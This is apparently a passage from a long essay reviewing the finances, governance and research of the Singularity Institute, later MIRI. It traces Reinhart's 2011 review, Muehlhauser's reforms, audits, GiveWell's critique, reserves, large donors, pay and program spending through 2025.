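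Some readers worried that the research might succeed. One critic called it "irrationally wrong" to design a world-changing AI in secret, without outside advice, and was more afraid of a working Friendly AI that fixed one set of human values on the universe for ever than of an ordinary AI built with reasonable care. A defender of secrecy put the chance of an AI turning out unfriendly at 80% if the Institute built it and more than 99% if anyone else did. The defender gave the Institute a 10% chance of finishing first, or less than 1% if it published its designs. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 3% chance of a good outcome with secrecy and at most about 1.2% without it. The defender admitted to exaggerating the numbers for effect, and the calculation also depends on publication not making anybody's AI safer. Advocates of openness argued that it would, because outside experts would catch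 mistakes, and that sharing work is how well-meaning groups recognise and help one another. Their opponents answered that careless groups would take the shared work and give nothing back. A possible compromise was to publish only the part of the design that dealt with values, but readers disagreed about whether it could be separated from the rest.

### Reviews of other organisations

Readers soon wanted similar reviews of other organisations. One asked about the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and found that the database Reinhart had used covered only American non-profits. Another found two reports on the Oxford group's website covering its activities and budgets for 2005 to 2007 and 2008 to 2010.

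There was more demand for a review of Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, which freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Several readers had signed up with one or the other, and one said a review could be "the difference between life and death". gwern had once skimmed Alcor's filings and remembered a loss of about $700,000 for 2008. Reinhart, an Alcor member himself, was willing to look into it after a rest. Another reader thought the job might be emotionally taxing and preferred to pay someone else to do it.

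*ALCOR finances*, posted on LessWrong on 12 July 2011, and *Case Study: Reading Edge's financial filings*, posted on 6 September, both linked to Reinhart's examination. The second was about the organisation behind the website Edge.org. One commenter had read the Edge filings for fun and enjoyed working out who its donors were. The commenter told other readers that they needn't be as thorough as Reinhart, because they could learn a lot from the forms in a single evening.

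## Did the Institute's later reforms meet the concerns?

Reinhart ended *SIAI - An Examination* by advising the Institute to move somewhere cheaper, save more, itemise program spending, and tell supporters more about what the researchers were doing. He also wanted a broader donor base and a way for donors to check the value of the research. Within about three years the Institute had met most of the requests about money and management. But it stayed in the Bay Area, it still depends on very large gifts, and the value of its research is still hard to check.

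### Muehlhauser's before-and-after list

Luke Muehlhauser became the Institute's executive director in November 2011. In May 2012 he posted a comparison of the Institute at that time with how it had been before September 2011, when it hired him and Louie Helm.

Before that September, he wrote, the Institute had no strategic plan, almost no detailed record of what its major projects cost, and either no donor database or a badly broken one. Staff kept no logs of their work and told supporters very little about it. The Institute had not followed good bookkeeping practice and had ignored its accountant's recommendations.

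By May 2012 the board had approved a strategic plan written with help from all the staff, and Muehlhauser was publishing monthly progress reports and tracking project costs in spreadsheets. The Institute also had a working donor database and, after the theft, was checking its bank accounts more closely. Muehlhauser said these changes showed an organisation "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", not one that was doing well.

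Reinhart could not have learned this from the tax returns, and it weakens some of his findings. He was most encouraged by the 2010 Summit's surplus, but the staff who reported it may have been estimating, since Muehlhauser thought the 2011 Summit was the only major project before his time with detailed cost records. They also told Reinhart that 2010 had brought in more donors than any earlier year, though the Institute had no reliable donor list at the time. If the Institute was ignoring its accountant, its books were probably in worse shape than the returns suggested.

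Muehlhauser saw some of the Institute's problems firsthand. He began as an intern in April 2011, the month Reinhart posted his draft, and was uncomfortable suggesting that people donate because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". He added that other people at the Institute felt the same. Reinhart, who was looking at the filings, was deciding to give more. Muehlhauser did have some reason to describe the past harshly, since the contrast flattered him, and he had not been there for most of it.

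### Money or competence?

Some of the improvements predated Muehlhauser's list. Amy Willey, whom the Institute hired in December 2009, got much of the credit for what followed. She built what Muehlhauser called a "real" board, which began meeting monthly in February 2010. She started monthly financial reports in December 2010, began tracking the Summit's expenses and looking for sponsors, and helped cancel programs that seemed to achieve little for their cost.

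Yudkowsky argued that none of these improvements could have happened without more funding than the Institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky, a member of his own board, and concluded that the barrier had been "a gap in general rationality". He pointed out that a strategic plan, a donor database and progress reports cost very little, and that one of his lists of research problems had taken him 16 hours. Other improvements cost less than things the Institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Much of what he had done came straight from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said it had never asked for their advice.

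Yudkowsky then explained that he hadn't meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded. Donations had kept the Institute going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

The two accounts are compatible, but Muehlhauser's explains more. The Institute's 2010 surplus would have paid for a bookkeeper several times over. A commenter who had watched other charities grow, including the Wikimedia Foundation, said most take years to make these obvious changes and feel stupid afterwards. Another remembered Anna Salamon reading beginners' management books while she ran the fellows program, so staff had made some effort to learn management, though apparently not how to run a charity.

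Nobody at the Institute seems to have credited Reinhart with these reforms. Staff had read and commented on his review, and the monthly reports and cost tracking are close to what he had asked for. But Willey's changes came before the review, Muehlhauser's list does not mention it, and anyone working through a guide for new non-profits would have arrived at the same reforms. Most likely, Reinhart and the new managers noticed the same gaps independently.

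### Audited accounts

In 2012 the Institute still had no independent audit. One LessWrong reader reported that a friend studying accounting had looked for one without success and said he would never give to a charity that lacked one. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but that the Institute would need a bookkeeper to put its records in order before anyone could audit them. He had interviewed one candidate and was about to interview two more. He also offered to reserve donations for an audit if donors asked him to.

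Yudkowsky added that the Institute had recently passed an IRS audit. That is some reassurance, but the IRS checks whether a charity has obeyed tax law, which is narrower than checking whether its accounts give a fair picture. He also said that under an IRS standard, charities were expected to start having audits once donations reached $2 million a year, but the $2 million threshold is California's and applies to revenue.

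The Institute kept to roughly that threshold. MIRI publishes accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and auditors' reports from 2016, which was five years after Reinhart's post and the first year its revenue passed $2 million. In a review, an accountant questions management and looks for figures that seem out of place, but does not carry out an auditor's tests.

The newest audit, in MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, dates from July 2026. The auditors concluded that the accounts were fair in all material respects. They gave no opinion on whether MIRI's internal controls work, which is normal in an audit of this kind. So donors worried about another theft still have to rely on MIRI's own description of who monitors the accounts.

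### GiveWell's assessment

Reinhart had suggested asking GiveWell for advice, and Holden Karnofsky was already looking at the Institute. Helm later objected to the notes of Karnofsky's February 2011 interview. He said Karnofsky had spoken only to Jasen Murray, who ran a summer program and knew nothing about the Institute's funding needs, and that calling this an interview with the Institute was "a complete lie".

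Karnofsky answered that he had written to Michael Vassar, the president, who put him in touch with Murray. Murray then asked him to show the notes to Willey and Vassar, and both sent corrections. Helm, who was in charge of fundraising, admitted that he hadn't known this, which supports Muehlhauser's complaint that staff were poorly connected with one another.

On 10 May 2011, eight days after Reinhart published his review, Karnofsky put a version of Reinhart's open question to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and supporter of the Institute. In their edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Karnofsky asked whether the Institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research output. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem.

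In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He thought it had several features of an ineffective organisation, and he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to their task. Few impressive people had endorsed it, it had rarely tested its abilities on problems with quick and clear results, and it seemed too confident of its own rationality. He judged that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating, though he thought it should have some funding.

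Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of it, especially about the Institute's past competence, which Karnofsky counted in the Institute's favour. In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. He defended the years spent on the Summit and LessWrong, arguing that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, so the Institute first had to find people who cared about the problem. On withholding money, he thought reforming the Institute would be easier than building a new one with the same donors and staff.

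The later accounts support part of this defence, since the Institute eventually raised enough money for a large research staff and spent it on one. ProPublica lists $80,257 in wages for staff other than executives in 2013, $864,521 in 2017 and $3.7 million in 2020.

Karnofsky was not persuaded in 2012. He replied that a charity aiming broadly to reduce the risks of AI gives donors less to check than one with a narrow technical mission, which can promise particular results and be held to them, so the broader charity has to be more impressive in other ways. He had enjoyed the Sequences and the Summit but didn't think they were enough.

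### Reserves

The Institute took more than two years to build the reserves Reinhart wanted. In 2011, the year of his review, its contributions fell by 12% and it spent slightly more than it took in. The table below compares its net assets with its spending in selected years. The figures come from ProPublica up to 2024 and from MIRI's audited accounts for 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Months of that year's spending |
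|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 5 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 30 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 43 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 52 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 28 |
| 2025 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 | 19 |

The Institute first met Reinhart's goal of a year's reserves in 2013 and has met it at the end of every year since. A single unusual gift of about $525,000, mentioned in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), helped it reach the goal in 2013. Spending also fell by almost half that year, after the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology. The Institute's program income dropped from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013.

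Reinhart had called the Summit a particular success and hoped it would fund other work. The Institute's finances did not suffer after the Summit was sold, however. Contributions rose by about a third in the following year, although they would have fallen without the unusual gift.

MIRI has been drawing on its reserves since 2022. Its deficit was about $5 million in both 2023 and 2024. It was about $3.1 million in 2025, but that figure includes unrealised investment gains, which the tax returns leave out. If all income stopped, the reserves at the end of 2025 would last about a year and a half at that year's rate of spending.

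### Large donors

Most of those savings came from 2021, when MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions. From 2022 to 2024 it received $3.4 million and spent $18.7 million.

MIRI's dependence on large donors is easy to miss in its latest returns. On its 2024 return, MIRI calculates that 66% of its support over five years came from the public, using a test that caps how much of each large donor's giving counts as public support. But the test excludes "unusual grants", and MIRI included only $5.3 million of its 2021 contributions. The $20.5 million it left out is more than half of everything donors gave in those five years. Much of that money probably came from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021 and tops MIRI's list of its largest donors.

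The list does show that MIRI no longer relies on Peter Thiel. Twelve donors have each given at least $500,000, and an earlier version of the page reported 4,488 distinct donors since 2000. However, five of the twelve are Ethereum investors or founders of cryptocurrency systems, including one who gave in 2026, so a fall in cryptocurrency prices could hurt several of MIRI's main supporters at once. Reinhart had hoped that a broad base of donors would make the Institute stable, but MIRI has instead become stable by saving a few huge gifts.

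### Location and pay

MIRI still rents an office in the Bay Area, under a lease that runs into 2027. Rent and occupancy cost $483,304 in 2025, about 6% of MIRI's spending, and it got back $243,975 by sharing the space. Salaries cost eight times as much as the rent, so moving would save much only if staff accepted lower pay elsewhere. Remote work was a partial alternative to moving, and Muehlhauser said in 2012 that remote collaborators were doing most of the Institute's work. In 2024 MIRI's chief financial officer was apparently also working remotely, as a contractor based outside the United States.

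Pay has changed far more. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. Its chief executive earned $241,531 in 2024. Yudkowsky's 2009 salary would be worth roughly $120,000 to $130,000 in 2024 prices. Reinhart wrote that he wasn't sure what salary would have made him balk.

According to the 2024 return, the board set officers' pay after looking at salaries in comparable jobs, and members with a conflict of interest did not vote. Yudkowsky chairs the board, and three of its five members are independent. MIRI doesn't explain on the return why Yudkowsky's pay tripled in a year. Reinhart had compared Yudkowsky with a software developer, and in 2021 MIRI paid a programmer, Edward Kmett, $599,902, within $68 of Yudkowsky's pay in 2024.

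The 2024 return, like the 2006 figures, is easy to misread. Executive compensation appears to have risen from $1.3 million to $3.1 million in a year, while other wages fell from $2.8 million to $1.2 million. Together they rose by only about 4%, and MIRI seems to have moved several well-paid researchers from the other-wages line to the executive line.

### Program spending and the value of the research

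Donors can now see roughly where the money goes. In 2024 MIRI spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach. In 2025, when Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book on the dangers of AI, it spent $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach. Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. Reinhart could not have seen a change like this in the short forms. The accounts still don't show what a particular paper or project cost.

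News about the research improved for several years. When Muehlhauser became director, a LessWrong reader claimed in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor* that essentially no academics thought the Institute was doing high-quality research, and asked what he would do about its reputation. In 2014 MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports.

A year later, in *2015 in review* (2016), MIRI graded its progress against its own forecasts. It reported more progress than expected on two of its research problems, less on a third, and about as much as expected on the rest. This is close to what Karnofsky had asked for, since MIRI had named its goals in advance and admitted where it fell short, although MIRI itself chose the goals and judged the results.

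Outside experts gave a less favourable view. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it organised reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations" about the research, citing other considerations. The grant can fairly be read as a vote of confidence in the organisation, but not as proof that its research was good.

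In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and over the next two years its annual spending more than doubled. Secrecy may be reasonable for work that could speed up dangerous AI, but it left ordinary donors with less information to judge MIRI by than they had in 2015.

MIRI has also changed its subject since Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews, which covered mathematical work on how an ideal AI would reason and make decisions. In 2024 MIRI's publications were about AI policy, such as what safety tests can and cannot prove and how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development. The 2016 reviews are therefore little evidence of the quality of these papers. But officials and other researchers can read and criticise the papers, which makes them easier to assess than private research.
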